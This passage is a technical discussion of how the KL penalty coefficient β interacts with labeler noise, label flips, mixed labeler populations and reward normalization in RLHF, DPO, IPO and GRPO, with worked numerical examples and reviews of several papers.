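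A search may also show that β matters less than expected. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. In one result it describes, the penalty increased the learned reward at a given divergence but not the true reward. If training stops well before the optimum, κ doesn't fully describe what limits the model's movement.

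### Beta as the weight of evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives β a meaning that does not depend on trial and error. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution, which expresses what one believed before seeing the evidence. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result to get the posterior. The closed-form policy has the same structure, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r̂/β) as the likelihood and the tuned policy as the posterior.

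Their appendix makes this precise by introducing an event O, which one can think of as "this response meets the standard". They define

P(O given y) = exp(r(y)),

where r is never positive, so that the result is a valid probability. Bayes' rule then gives P(y given O) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)). This is the KL-regularized optimum with β = 1. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, for instance, the tuned policy is the reference policy conditioned on being inoffensive. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty therefore approximates this posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for agents that take a sequence of actions, keeping β explicit.

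This reading explains why the penalty belongs in the objective even when the reward is perfect. The penalty turns the task into updating a distribution, which can keep its variety. The reading also separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it, so a developer can ask which of the two went wrong.

For other values of β, you can think of 1/β as the number of times the evidence counts. In the example with s = 1, the learned gap between the best and worst responses corresponds to a likelihood ratio of e², or about 7.4. Setting β to 0.5 squares this ratio, as if two independent observations had each favored the best response by 7.4 to 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also describes a strong penalty as producing only a modest update.

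What the evidence is about determines whether the update should depend on s. Let O mean "a labeler from this group picks this response from the full set". If the Bradley–Terry model extends to choices among many responses, the probability of O is proportional to exp(r∗/s). Noisy labelers pick good responses less reliably, so learning that one of them picked a response gives less information about which response it was. The update should therefore be weaker, and β = 1 weakens it by the right amount. This is the best justification for updating less when labelers are noisier, because the noise is part of the event itself and does not average out.

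Most developers, however, use labels to find out which response is actually better. Suppose they are deciding whether A's true reward exceeds B's by 2 or the reverse, and the labelers have a noise scale of 2. Each label favors the matching hypothesis by a ratio of e, so 73 labels for A and 27 for B favor the first hypothesis by e⁴⁶. More labels would raise this ratio further. The KL-regularized policy at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of A over B by only e², however many labels there are. In this problem, noise should be accounted for when estimating the reward, where enough labels overcome it, and not again when updating the policy.

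The theory does not determine this choice, so the developer has to make it. Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 in their proof and remark that other values can be absorbed into the reward. That is mathematically correct, but choosing β then becomes choosing the reward's unit, which comparisons do not determine. They acknowledge that the Bayesian view so far offers "limited guidance" on choosing such settings.

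### Beta as a way to match human choices

A more specific target is a model whose responses vary as human choices do. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that always names the majority's favorite would hide the split. In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, the tuned model almost entirely disregards minority preferences.

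Standard training distorts the proportions through both the KL coefficient β and the reference policy. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, so the odds are 7 to 3. If the reference policy chooses each equally often, β = 0.5 squares the odds, and the model chooses apples 84% of the time. With β = 0.1 it chooses them 99.98% of the time. Setting β to 1 removes this distortion but leaves the influence of the reference. If the reference already favored apples 90 to 10, the tuned model would choose apples at odds of 21 to 1, or 95% of the time.

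Xiao and colleagues define a preference-matching policy as one with π(y) ∝ exp(r̂(y)), and work out which penalties produce it. For a single prompt with k possible responses, they maximize the sum of π_i·[r̂_i + R(π_i)], where R is an unknown function of the response's probability. At the maximum, r̂_i + R(π_i) + π_i·R′(π_i) must be the same for every response. Matching requires r̂_i to equal log π_i plus a constant. The derivative of π·R(π) must therefore be −log π plus a constant, and integrating gives

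**R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.**

Neither constant affects the optimum. C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's score, and C₂/π averages to k·C₂ whatever the policy is. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the policy's entropy. Preference matching therefore requires an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 and no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The usual KL penalty has the same effect only when β is 1 and the reference policy is uniform.

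The reference policy in the three-response example is uniform, so β = 1 should match both groups. The policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for the labelers with s = 1, and 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 for those with s = 2. The second policy favors the best response over the worst by 73 to 27, the same ratio as those labelers. β stays at 1 whatever the noise scale, but the policy changes with the noise because κ equals s. A developer who wants to reproduce the labelers' choice frequencies has no reason to correct for this, because those frequencies include the effect of the noise.

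In practice, the entropy bonus encouraged the model to produce meaningless text, because it rewards variety and most strings of tokens are meaningless. When Xiao and colleagues applied the method directly to OPT-1.3B, a small language model, its perplexity rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard training. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model assigns to each token, and text was unnatural at values this high. They therefore kept the entropy bonus only for responses whose probability under the reference model exceeded a threshold, and used the ordinary KL term for the rest.

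With this change, the mismatch between the model's pairwise preferences and the reward model's fell by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B, at the best settings. The Llama model's responses also became more than twice as long, and their entropy fell, so a closer match did not mean more variety. One weakness of the mismatch measure is that it compares the probabilities of two whole texts, and a longer text is usually far less probable than a shorter one, even if the model often expresses the same opinion in other words.

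Xiao and colleagues also varied the reward scale in these experiments. The theory requires β = 1, but they also tried 0.1 and 0.5, dividing the learned reward by β and arguing that the result might approximate the true reward better. This is reasonable if a briefly trained reward model underestimates the gaps between rewards. But dividing by β also changes the frequencies that the language model is supposed to match, so the mismatch scores at different values of β are measured against different targets.

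Some disagreement between labelers is error. If 27% of labelers pick the wrong answer to an arithmetic question because they are in a hurry, a preference-matching model will favor the wrong answer over the right one 27% of the time. Xiao and colleagues avoid the clearest cases by requiring a match only where there is no single correct answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues instead for lower temperatures, which work like a majority vote and remove random mistakes. It cites a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons. Korbak and colleagues describe the corresponding 63% as agreement between labelers and researchers, not between pairs of labelers. Neither figure shows how much of the disagreement is error and how much is taste, which is harder to work out when developers pool labelers with different values.

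*Diverse Preference Learning* splits the KL penalty into an entropy bonus with weight α and a term with weight β that rewards responses the reference policy finds likely. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref^(β/α)·exp(r̂/α), and ordinary KL regularization is the case α = β. Substituting r∗/s for r̂ turns the reward term into exp(r∗/(αs)) and leaves the exponent on the reference unchanged. Doubling the noise therefore weakens the policy's response to reward as before, and undoing this requires halving both weights. In the paper's experiments, the best results came from values of α between the ordinary setting and 1, which gives minority preferences proportional weight.

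## When noise is not a single number

So far, one noise scale s has applied to every label in a dataset, so a single number, κ = βs, described the strength of the KL penalty. But in practice some prompts are harder to judge than others, and careful and careless people often label the same dataset. The learned rewards then differ from the true ones by more than a constant factor, and the strength of the penalty can depend on the prompt or on the size of the reward gap.

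### Noise that differs between prompts

Suppose labelers compare two answers to a simple factual question with a noise scale of 0.5, and two answers to a difficult legal question with a noise scale of 2. For both questions, the true gap is 1 and the reference policy finds the two answers equally likely. The learned gaps are 2 for the factual question and 0.5 for the legal one. With β = 0.5, κ is 0.25 for the factual question and 1 for the legal one, so the tuned model gives the better answer 98% and 73% of the time, respectively. The model stays closer to the reference on the legal question, even though the true gap is the same.

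This also wastes divergence. The policy moves 0.60 nats from the reference on the factual question and 0.11 on the legal one, and gives the better answer 85.7% of the time on average. Spreading the same total evenly would raise that to 89.5% on both prompts. A fixed total of divergence yields the most true reward when one more nat would add the same amount on every prompt, which requires κ to be equal across prompts. A developer who knew the noise on each prompt could equalize κ by setting β proportional to 1/s, here about 0.93 for the factual question and 0.23 for the legal one.

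Noise can also vary between pairs of responses to the same prompt, and then there may be no reward function that fits the labels exactly. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The noise scale is 1 when labelers compare neighbors but 2 when they compare the best with the worst, perhaps because those two differ greatly in style. The log-odds of preferring the better response are then 1 for all three pairs, but under any reward function the gap between best and worst must equal the sum of the other two gaps. With equally many labels on each pair, the fitted gap between neighbors is about 0.68. The reward model therefore predicts 66% agreement on neighboring pairs and 80% on the best and worst, when the real figure is 73% for all three. The labelers all share the same underlying ranking here, so the misfit does not require a cycle like the one Dong and colleagues constructed.

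### A separate beta for each pair

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, let β vary from pair to pair. Before training, three language models rate every pair in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with 59,960 pairs. They rate how large the difference between the two responses is and how confident they are that the recorded preference is right, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The pair's coefficient is then

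β_i = 0.03 + 0.27 · magnitude · confidence.

A pair rated 0.9 on both counts gets a β of about 0.25, and a pair rated 0.2 on both gets about 0.04. Training is otherwise ordinary DPO.

If higher confidence goes with lower noise, this part of the formula moves β in the direction that would equalize κ. The magnitude rating is harder to justify because it makes β larger on pairs with larger gaps. DPO's loss on a pair is lowest when the log-ratio gap Δ equals the true gap divided by β_i·s_i, so the larger β cancels some of the difference between large and small gaps. Relative to differences in style, a fully trained model would separate a dangerous answer from a safe one less sharply than it would with a fixed β.

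He and colleagues want the opposite, and describe a larger β as producing stronger updates. That is true early in training. The gradient on a pair is proportional to β_i·σ(−β_i·Δ), so at Δ = 0 it is about six times as large for a pair with β = 0.25 as for one with β = 0.04. But the high-β gradient shrinks faster as Δ grows, and once Δ passes about 11 on both pairs, the low-β gradient is larger. Whether the method emphasizes the intended pairs therefore depends on when training stops.

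He and colleagues prove that multiplying each pair's loss by a fixed weight cannot, in general, reproduce the effect of a given β_i, because the weight needed to do so changes with Δ. Changing β moves the value of Δ that minimizes a pair's average loss, whereas a weight leaves that value the same and changes only how much the pair counts when pairs conflict.

The method beat DPO with a tuned global β on two of the four models tested, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters, judged by AlpacaEval 2 win rates adjusted for response length. It removes the need to search for β separately for each model, but these results are weak evidence that the ratings measure noise. The rating models receive the text and the recorded preference, but no measurement of how often people disagree. The range from 0.03 to 0.3 was also chosen by hand, so the overall level of κ is no better determined than before.

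### Labels flipped at random

Some errors have nothing to do with how close the responses are. A labeler may misread the instructions or click the wrong button. Suppose that a random fraction e of the labels point the opposite way from the labeler's judgment. The probability that the label favors the better response is then

P = (1 − e)·σ(gap/s) + e·σ(−gap/s) = e + (1 − 2e)·σ(gap/s).

This probability never exceeds 1 − e, so the learned gap on a pair can't exceed log((1 − e)/e), however much better one response is. With 10% flips, the ceiling is log 9, or about 2.2. The table shows the gap training would learn from unlimited labels on a single pair. Its last column describes a mixture of labelers, discussed below.

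| True gap | s = 1, no flips | s = 1, 10% flips | Half with s = 0.5, half with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.05 | 2.76 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 2.19 | 4.70 |

For small gaps, label flips act like extra temperature. At a flip rate of e = 0.1, they multiply the learned gap by about 1 − 2e, or 0.8, as a noise scale of s = 1.25 would. They shrink large gaps much more. A true gap of 4 is learned as if s were about 2, and a gap of 8 as if s were 3.6. The KL penalty is therefore strongest, relative to the true reward, where the responses differ most. At β = 0.5, the tuned model can multiply the odds of the better response by at most 81, however bad the other response is.

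The learned gaps also stop adding up. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, training on each pair alone gives gaps of 1.42, but direct comparisons of A and C give 2.05 instead of 2.83, so no single set of rewards can match all three gaps. The ranking stays the same, though. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, the fitted reward orders responses by their Borda score, the probability that a labeler prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Flips turn a Borda score of s into e + (1 − 2e)·s, which preserves the order as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

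Christiano and colleagues allowed for this kind of error early on, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of short clips of behavior. Their fitted choice model included a fixed 10% chance that the person chose uniformly at random, according to vitalab's summary of the work, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2024). Half of such choices are right by luck, so this equals a flip rate of 5%, and the predicted probability is 0.05 + 0.9·σ(gap).

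Overestimating the flip rate can do more harm than underestimating it. If the real rate is 10% and the formula assumes 5%, it recovers true gaps of 1 and 4 as 0.87 and 2.56, which is still better than ignoring flips. If there are no flips, labelers with s = 1 agree 98% of the time on a gap of 4. With an assumed rate of 5%, the formula can't produce agreement above 95%, so the fitted gap grows without limit.

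*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) discusses two later corrections that also use one flip rate for the whole dataset. Conservative DPO smooths the labels, so that each counts partly for the rejected response. This keeps Δ finite but shrinks the gaps a second time. With 10% real flips and 10% smoothing, the targets for true gaps of 1 and 4 fall to 0.61 and 1.44. rDPO corrects the loss so that on average it equals the loss on unflipped labels. Given the right flip rate, it recovers the gaps of 1 and 4, but these are still differences in r∗/s, so knowing e exactly would not reveal the noise scale.

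### Telling flips from temperature

The agreement rate on one pair is not enough to tell flips from a larger noise scale. A true gap of 1 gives 68% agreement with either 10% flips or no flips and a noise scale of 1.29. Separating them requires the shape of the curve across several pairs. In the chain above, flips give 80% agreement on A against B and on B against C, and 89% on A against C. A larger noise scale alone would give 94% on the last pair, because log-odds would add. With 200 labels on each pair, the difference is about two standard errors. Even then, flips are not the only explanation, since errors with longer tails than the Gumbel's or a mixture of careful and careless labelers would also flatten the curve.

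Identifying individual flips is harder still. Luo and colleagues give every label a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and model its probability as

w · (probability that the true preference agrees) + (1 − w) · (probability that it disagrees).

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of ½ makes the label uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses it. Training alternates between updating the policy and lowering the weights of labels that the current policy strongly contradicts. A penalty on low weights keeps most of them at exactly 1. With one free weight per label, the model could fit any dataset, so the method relies on most labels being right and on the first DPO fit learning roughly the right preferences.

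Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any method can detect flipped labels. If the learned gap d is exactly right and the prior probability of a flip is 1/2, the best possible test of a single label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), which is 27% for a gap of 1, 12% for a gap of 2 and 0.7% for a gap of 5. Recovering every flip among n labels requires gaps on the order of log n, about 11 for a dataset of 60,000.

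Temperature also produces labels that favor the worse response. With s = 1 and a gap of 1, 27% of labels do so even with no flips. If an algorithm reverses these labels, the resulting data look more consistent than the labelers were, the fitted gaps grow, and a fixed β restrains the model less. Luo and colleagues note that the gaps grow as training sharpens the policy, and that lowering weights enlarges them further. To keep the method from down-weighting more and more labels, they divide the gaps by a robust measure of the gaps' spread before choosing weights. β cancels out of that step, but the policy update still uses the undivided gaps.

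In the language-model experiment, 10% to 30% of the labels were flipped. The win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on the original labels. The method may have repaired mistakes in the original labels, or reversing labels that reflected ordinary disagreement may have let the model move further from its reference. Comparing win rates at equal divergence from the reference would help separate these explanations.

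### Pooling careful and careless labelers

The last column of the table describes a dataset in which half the labels come from people with a noise scale of 0.5 and half from people with a noise scale of 2. Both groups share the same true reward. For a true reward gap of 1, the first group picks the better response 88% of the time and the second 62%. The pooled rate is 75%, which gives a learned gap of 1.11. For a true gap of 4, the pooled rate is 94% and the learned gap is 2.76.

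No single noise scale produces both numbers. For very small gaps, the learned gap is the true gap times the average of 1/s, so the pool behaves like labelers with s = 0.8. For very large gaps, the careless half makes nearly all the mistakes, and the equivalent noise scale approaches 2. At β = 0.5, κ is about 0.45 for a true gap of 1 and 0.73 for a true gap of 4. So a developer who tuned β on subtle differences would restrain the model more than intended when the differences are large.

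One remedy is to estimate a temperature for each group. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) does this for labels grouped by the values behind them, using labelers' written reasons, an established list of human values or demographic information. Its choice model divides the difference in reward by a temperature learned for each group during training. In the example above, we could use such a model to estimate that the careless group's temperature is four times the careful group's, but not whether the temperatures are 0.5 and 2 or 1 and 4, because the unit of reward is still arbitrary.

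The developer still has to choose a unit for the reward, and the effect of a given β depends on that choice. If the unit is the careful group's noise, a true gap of 1 becomes a learned gap of 2, and training with β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better response by 55. If the unit is the careless group's noise, the learned gap is 0.5 and the factor is 2.7. The better noise model improves the predictions for both groups, but κ still differs by a factor of four depending on the unit.

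Even the ratio of temperatures can be identified only if the groups share a reward, and Parappan and Henao let the reward vary by group too. The estimated ratio then depends on what the network can represent and how training constrains it, so it is not a safe measure of which group was more careless.

### A dispute in choice modeling

Economists and marketing researchers have argued over the same problem, using data on choices between products or transport routes. In their models, a person's utility is a weighted sum of attributes such as price and travel time. If one person's estimated weights are all twice another's, the first person may care twice as much about everything or may choose with half as much noise. Choice modelers call the second possibility scale heterogeneity.

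Fiebig and colleagues (2010) argued that much of the variation between people comes from differences in scale. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, they combined a random scale for each person with random weights for each attribute and fitted several models to 10 datasets. Models with a random scale did better than the usual alternative in all 10, by two standard criteria that reward a good fit and penalize extra parameters. The random scale could account for both people who decided almost entirely on one attribute and people whose choices looked nearly random.

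Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that people differ in scale but deny that models with a random scale measure this difference. Choices depend only on the product of a person's scale and weights, so the data can show at most how that product varies across people. A random scale gives the product a more flexible distribution, such as a lognormal variable times a normal one, which often fits the data better. Hess and Rose argue that this improvement would appear whatever the source of the variation.

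*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) describes the problem in terms of correlations. A person with a large scale has large weights on every attribute, so differences in scale make the weights rise and fall together. But tastes can also be correlated. Households that respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also tend to respond strongly to cheap loans. If the estimated correlation between these two weights is 0.3, we cannot tell from the choices how much of it comes from scale. With K attributes, a general model has K(K − 1)/2 correlations. The usual random-scale model replaces them with one parameter, which captures whatever correlation there is.

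The identification argument seems decisive against the strong claim, and the better fit in 10 datasets does not rebut it. A weaker claim still holds if one assumes that everyone's weights are in the same proportions. People then differ only in scale, and their relative scales can be estimated. But few people would believe this assumption for products, and it is hardly safer for chatbot answers. Suppose one labeler's fitted weights on accuracy and tone are 2 and 1, and another's are 2 and 0.25. The second labeler may have the same noise as the first and care less about tone, or may have half the noise, care half as much about accuracy and care an eighth as much about tone.

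Hess and Rose allow two exceptions. Researchers can link scale to something they measure, such as a feature of the choice task, though differences in taste may still affect the estimate. They can also add a second kind of observation that depends on scale and model it with its own equation.

### When labelers want different things

A careless person and a person with weak preferences can produce the same labels, but the two people should not count equally if the aim is to maximize users' average utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how well comparisons can serve that aim. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, with the same noise scale for all users. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the method's average utility, in the worst case over populations.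 A distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of the best achievable average utility.

With one comparison from each user and no KL constraint, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(1/(2s)) · (1 + exp(−1/s)) / (1 − exp(−1/s)),

when there are many possible responses. (Gölz and colleagues write β for 1/s, which has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) The bound is 1.08 at s = 1, 2.5 at s = 0.2 and 5 at s = 0.1. Less noise makes the worst case worse.

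For example, let s be 0.1, and suppose a minority of 19.7% values response A at 1 and B at 0, while everyone else values B at 0.05 and A at 0. The minority nearly always votes for A, and the majority votes for B only 62% of the time. The votes tie, but A's average utility is 0.197 and B's is 0.040, a ratio of almost 5. With s = 1, a tie would need a minority of only 5.1%, and the average utilities would be 0.051 and 0.047. When noise is large, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line over the possible gaps, so a preference twenty times as strong moves the vote almost twenty times as far from 50%. With little noise, the curve flattens at large gaps, and strong preferences hardly count for more than moderate ones. The lower bound comes from a similar population with many responses, where every pair ties and the data can't be used to identify the valuable response.

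RLHF and DPO can do worse than the bound. Without a KL constraint, their worst-case distortion is at least about 1/s when s is small. With a constraint, it can grow exponentially in 1/s. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which labelers compare A and B mostly with a popular third response, C, and rarely with each other. The reference policy gives C almost no probability, so the constraint effectively limits the choice to A and B. But the learned rewards for A and B mostly reflect how each did against C, so a tiny minority that loves B can raise its reward above A's, even though most people prefer A.

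Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by dropping the reward. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat in a vote, and Gölz and colleagues prove that it attains the lower bound with or without that limit. Noise still weakens their guarantee, because the error term from having a finite number of labels is proportional to s.

Choosing the penalty strength β well cannot remove this distortion. Gölz and colleagues compare policies within the same KL limit, and multiplying the learned reward by a constant does not change which of those policies scores highest. The assumption of a common noise scale also matters a lot. If careful and careless labelers share the same utilities, a model with one noise scale treats the careful ones as having more at stake.

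Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, keep that assumption but let the policy depend on what a service knows about its users. Their algorithm matches the optimal bound simultaneously in every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. When almost everyone in a group has the same favorite response and the KL limit permits it, the group's distortion approaches 1 regardless of the noise. They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with a single policy for everyone.

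### Nearly noiseless and singly labeled pairs

At the other extreme, label noise approaches zero. The learned reward gap is the log-odds of the labels, which is 4.6 at 99% agreement, 6.9 at 99.9% and infinite at 100%. With β = 0.1, DPO's target for Δ is ten times this gap. For any fixed β, the effect of the KL penalty shrinks to zero as agreement approaches 100%.

Developers can create this situation themselves. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the labels on a pair with the majority vote. If five labelers with s = 1 face a true gap of 1, each is right 73% of the time, but their majority is right 88% of the time. The learned gap is then 1.95 instead of 1, and for a true gap of 2 it is 4.25. Voting roughly halves κ, even though each labeler is as noisy as before.

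A pair with a single label is always unanimous. If the network can fit that pair independently of the others, no finite reward gap minimizes its loss, as with the earlier pair that had five unanimous labelers, so the gap's size depends on the training procedure. Suppose gradient descent acts directly on the gap d. Then d grows at a rate proportional to σ(−d), which is close to exp(−d) once d is large, so d grows like the logarithm of training time. Training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the reward gap, or 23 to DPO's log-ratio gap at β = 0.1. Adding a regularization penalty of (λ/2)·d² to the loss stops the gap at 3.4 when λ is 0.01 and at 5.2 when λ is 0.001. The shared parameters of a real network also limit the gap's growth, but less so once the network begins to memorize individual labels.

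Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, propose a different loss, known as identity preference optimization (IPO). The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives it as

(βΔ − ½)².

To see what it aims for, take a pair on which labelers choose A with probability p, and let x be β times the log-ratio gap in A's favor. The average loss is p·(x − ½)² + (1 − p)·(x + ½)². Its derivative is 2x − (2p − 1), so the minimum is at x = p − ½, and

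**Δ = (p − ½)/β.**

IPO's target never exceeds 1/(2β). At β = 0.1, complete agreement gives Δ = 5, which multiplies the odds by 148. DPO's target is already Δ = 46 at 99% agreement. The survey reports that in a small artificial problem with a few fixed options, DPO tended to overfit and IPO could avoid it.

IPO does not assume the Bradley–Terry model, but its target still depends on labeler noise through p. If labelers do follow Bradley–Terry, doubling s from 1 to 2 cuts the target for a true gap of 1 nearly in half, from 0.231/β to 0.122/β. For a true gap of 8, the target falls by only 4%. Changes in noise therefore have little effect on IPO's targets for clear preferences, but affect its targets for subtle ones almost as much as they affect DPO's. When each pair has only one label, p is 1 for every pair taken alone, so close calls and obvious ones have the same target unless the network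 averages over similar pairs.

The KL coefficient β also has different units in IPO and DPO. IPO weighs the KL penalty against the probability p of winning a comparison, so β is the gain in win probability needed to justify one more nat of KL. When p is close to ½, p − ½ is about a quarter of the log-odds, so a given β restrains the model about four times as strongly in IPO as in DPO.

### What calibration can correct

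A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often labelers choose each response. For example, labelers should choose the higher-scoring response in 73% of pairs with a learned reward gap of 1. Developers can check this on labels held out of training. If the gaps are too large or too small overall, developers can multiply all rewards by a constant c, chosen to minimize the average of −log σ(c·gap) on the held-out labels.

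Calibration multiplies the reward gaps by a constant c to correct for training too long or regularizing too little. Suppose an overtrained reward model gives gaps of 3 on pairs where held-out labelers agree 73% of the time. The best c is one third, since a gap of 1 corresponds to 73% agreement. Without the correction, training a policy with β = 0.1 would have the same effect as using the calibrated reward with β = 0.033. Calibration thus makes a given β have the same effect for two reward models fitted to the same labels for different lengths of time. For DPO, calibration is only a diagnostic, since rescaling βΔ after training leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged.

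A single multiplier cannot undo changes in shape. In the pool of careful and careless labelers, a prediction of 75% for a true gap of 1 is calibrated overall but wrong for both groups, whose actual rates are 88% and 62%. Parappan and Henao aim for multicalibration, which requires the probabilities to be right within each group. The held-out labels also have to resemble the ones that matter. Calibrating against majority votes would build in the larger gaps that voting creates, and calibrating on the reference policy's responses gives little information about the different responses a tuned model may produce.

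Calibration cannot reveal s either, because the held-out labels contain the same noise as the training labels. In the earlier example of three responses and two groups of labelers, each group's reward model is perfectly calibrated to its own labels, yet the same β gives one policy twice the κ of the other.

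## Reward normalization and KL targets

Developers often shift or rescale a reward model's scores before training a policy on them, and some set a target for the KL divergence instead of fixing β. Several of these procedures cancel the noise scale s, and the strength of the penalty then usually depends on how much the sampled responses differ in quality.

### Subtracting a mean

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shifted the learned reward by a constant so that the dataset's reference summaries scored 0 on average. The constant cancels in the tuned policy and leaves the reward gaps between responses unchanged, so κ is still βs.

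Subtracting a mean also makes updates less erratic. Reinforcement learning estimates each update from a few sampled responses, and subtracting the mean reward reduces the noise in these estimates without changing their expected direction. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the mean of a group of G samples is the same as subtracting the mean of the other G − 1 samples and multiplying by (G − 1)/G, a factor that does not depend on s either.

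### Dividing by the reward spread

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, went further. They rescaled the learned reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 over responses sampled from the reference policy. Let w be the reward spread of r∗ under that policy. With unlimited data the spread of r̂ is w/s, and dividing by it gives

(r∗/s) / (w/s) = r∗/w.

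The noise scale cancels, and the tuned policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(r∗/(βw)). The effective KL coefficient is therefore **κ = β·w**.

After normalization, two groups of labelers who share the same true reward and judge responses from the same reference policy lead to the same tuned policy at the same β. But κ depends on how varied the sampled responses are. If a developer lowers the reference policy's sampling temperature and the reward spread falls by half, so does κ. At a given β, tuning raises the odds of a response relative to one that is one standard deviation worse by the same factor, whether the two are a helpful answer and a dangerous one or two nearly identical summaries.

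Errors in the reward model bring some of the noise dependence back. Suppose the errors are unrelated to r∗ and have a standard deviation of u across responses, in the units of r̂. The measured spread is then √(w²/s² + u²), and dividing by it gives

κ = β·√(w² + s²u²).

The table takes w = 1.

| Noise scale s | κ without rescaling | κ after rescaling, no errors | κ after rescaling, u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
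| 1 | β | β | 1.12β |
| 2 | 2β | β | 1.41β |
| 4 | 4β | β | 2.24β |

More labels reduce u, so this extra restraint fades as data accumulate, as caution about estimation error should. But rescaling can also amplify errors. A heavily regularized reward model fitted to very few labels gives all responses nearly the same reward, so at a fixed β the policy barely moves. Dividing these scores by their tiny standard deviation rescales it to 1, even though the scores are mostly error.

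Ziegler and colleagues measured the spread of rewards over all prompts together. Differences between the prompts' average rewards, which depend on the constants that comparisons leave undetermined, add to this spread just as errors do. A developer can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's mean before measuring the spread.

### Dividing within each prompt

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method used for DeepSeek-R1, rescales rewards separately for each prompt. The model samples a group of G responses, and each response gets an advantage

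A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. Multiplying every reward by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged for any group size, so s cancels exactly. This holds even when noise differs between prompts, because each prompt's advantages depend only on that prompt's rewards.

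Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where this training settles. They ignore clipping, a rule that limits the size of each update. GRPO estimates its penalty from responses sampled from the previous policy π_old, using the quantity π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1. For large groups, the derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) is

A(y) + β·π_old(y)·[π_ref(y)/π(y)² − 1/π(y)].

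At an optimum this must equal the same number λ for every response that keeps some probability. At a fixed point, π_old also equals π, so the condition becomes A(y) + β·[π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1] = λ. Multiplying by π(y) and summing over responses shows that λ is the average advantage, which is zero. Rearranging gives

**π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − A(y)/β), where A(y) = [r∗(y) − m]/w_π.**

Here m and w_π are the mean and spread of the true reward on this prompt under the tuned policy. Vojnovic and Yun point out that the effective KL coefficient is βw_π. As the policy concentrates on one response, w_π shrinks, and the penalty weakens relative to the reward.

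The formula has no exponential because, at a fixed point, GRPO's penalty has the same gradient as KL(π_ref ‖ π), which reverses the usual order of the two policies. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) instead derives updates proportional to π_ref·exp(A/β). Both formulas depend on the reward only through A, so s cancels in both.

Dividing by the spread has its largest effect on prompts whose responses are nearly equal in quality. Suppose two responses have a true reward gap d, and the tuned policy gives the better one probability p. The better response's reward exceeds the mean by (1 − p)·d, and the spread is d·√(p(1 − p)). Dividing the first by the second cancels d and leaves A = √((1 − p)/p). Vojnovic and Yun mention a default β of 0.04 in TRL, a widely used training library. If the reference policy splits evenly between the responses, GRPO with this β gives the better one 99.96% of the probability,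 whether the gap is 1 or 0.01. With the same β and s = 1, ordinary KL-regularized training would give it 56% when the gap is 0.01.

If two responses are equally good, a small error in the reward model, once normalized, moves the policy almost entirely to whichever response the error favors. Implementations often add a small constant to the standard deviation, as in the version of GRPO described in *FG-ExPO* (2026), but this helps only when the standard deviation is no larger than the constant.

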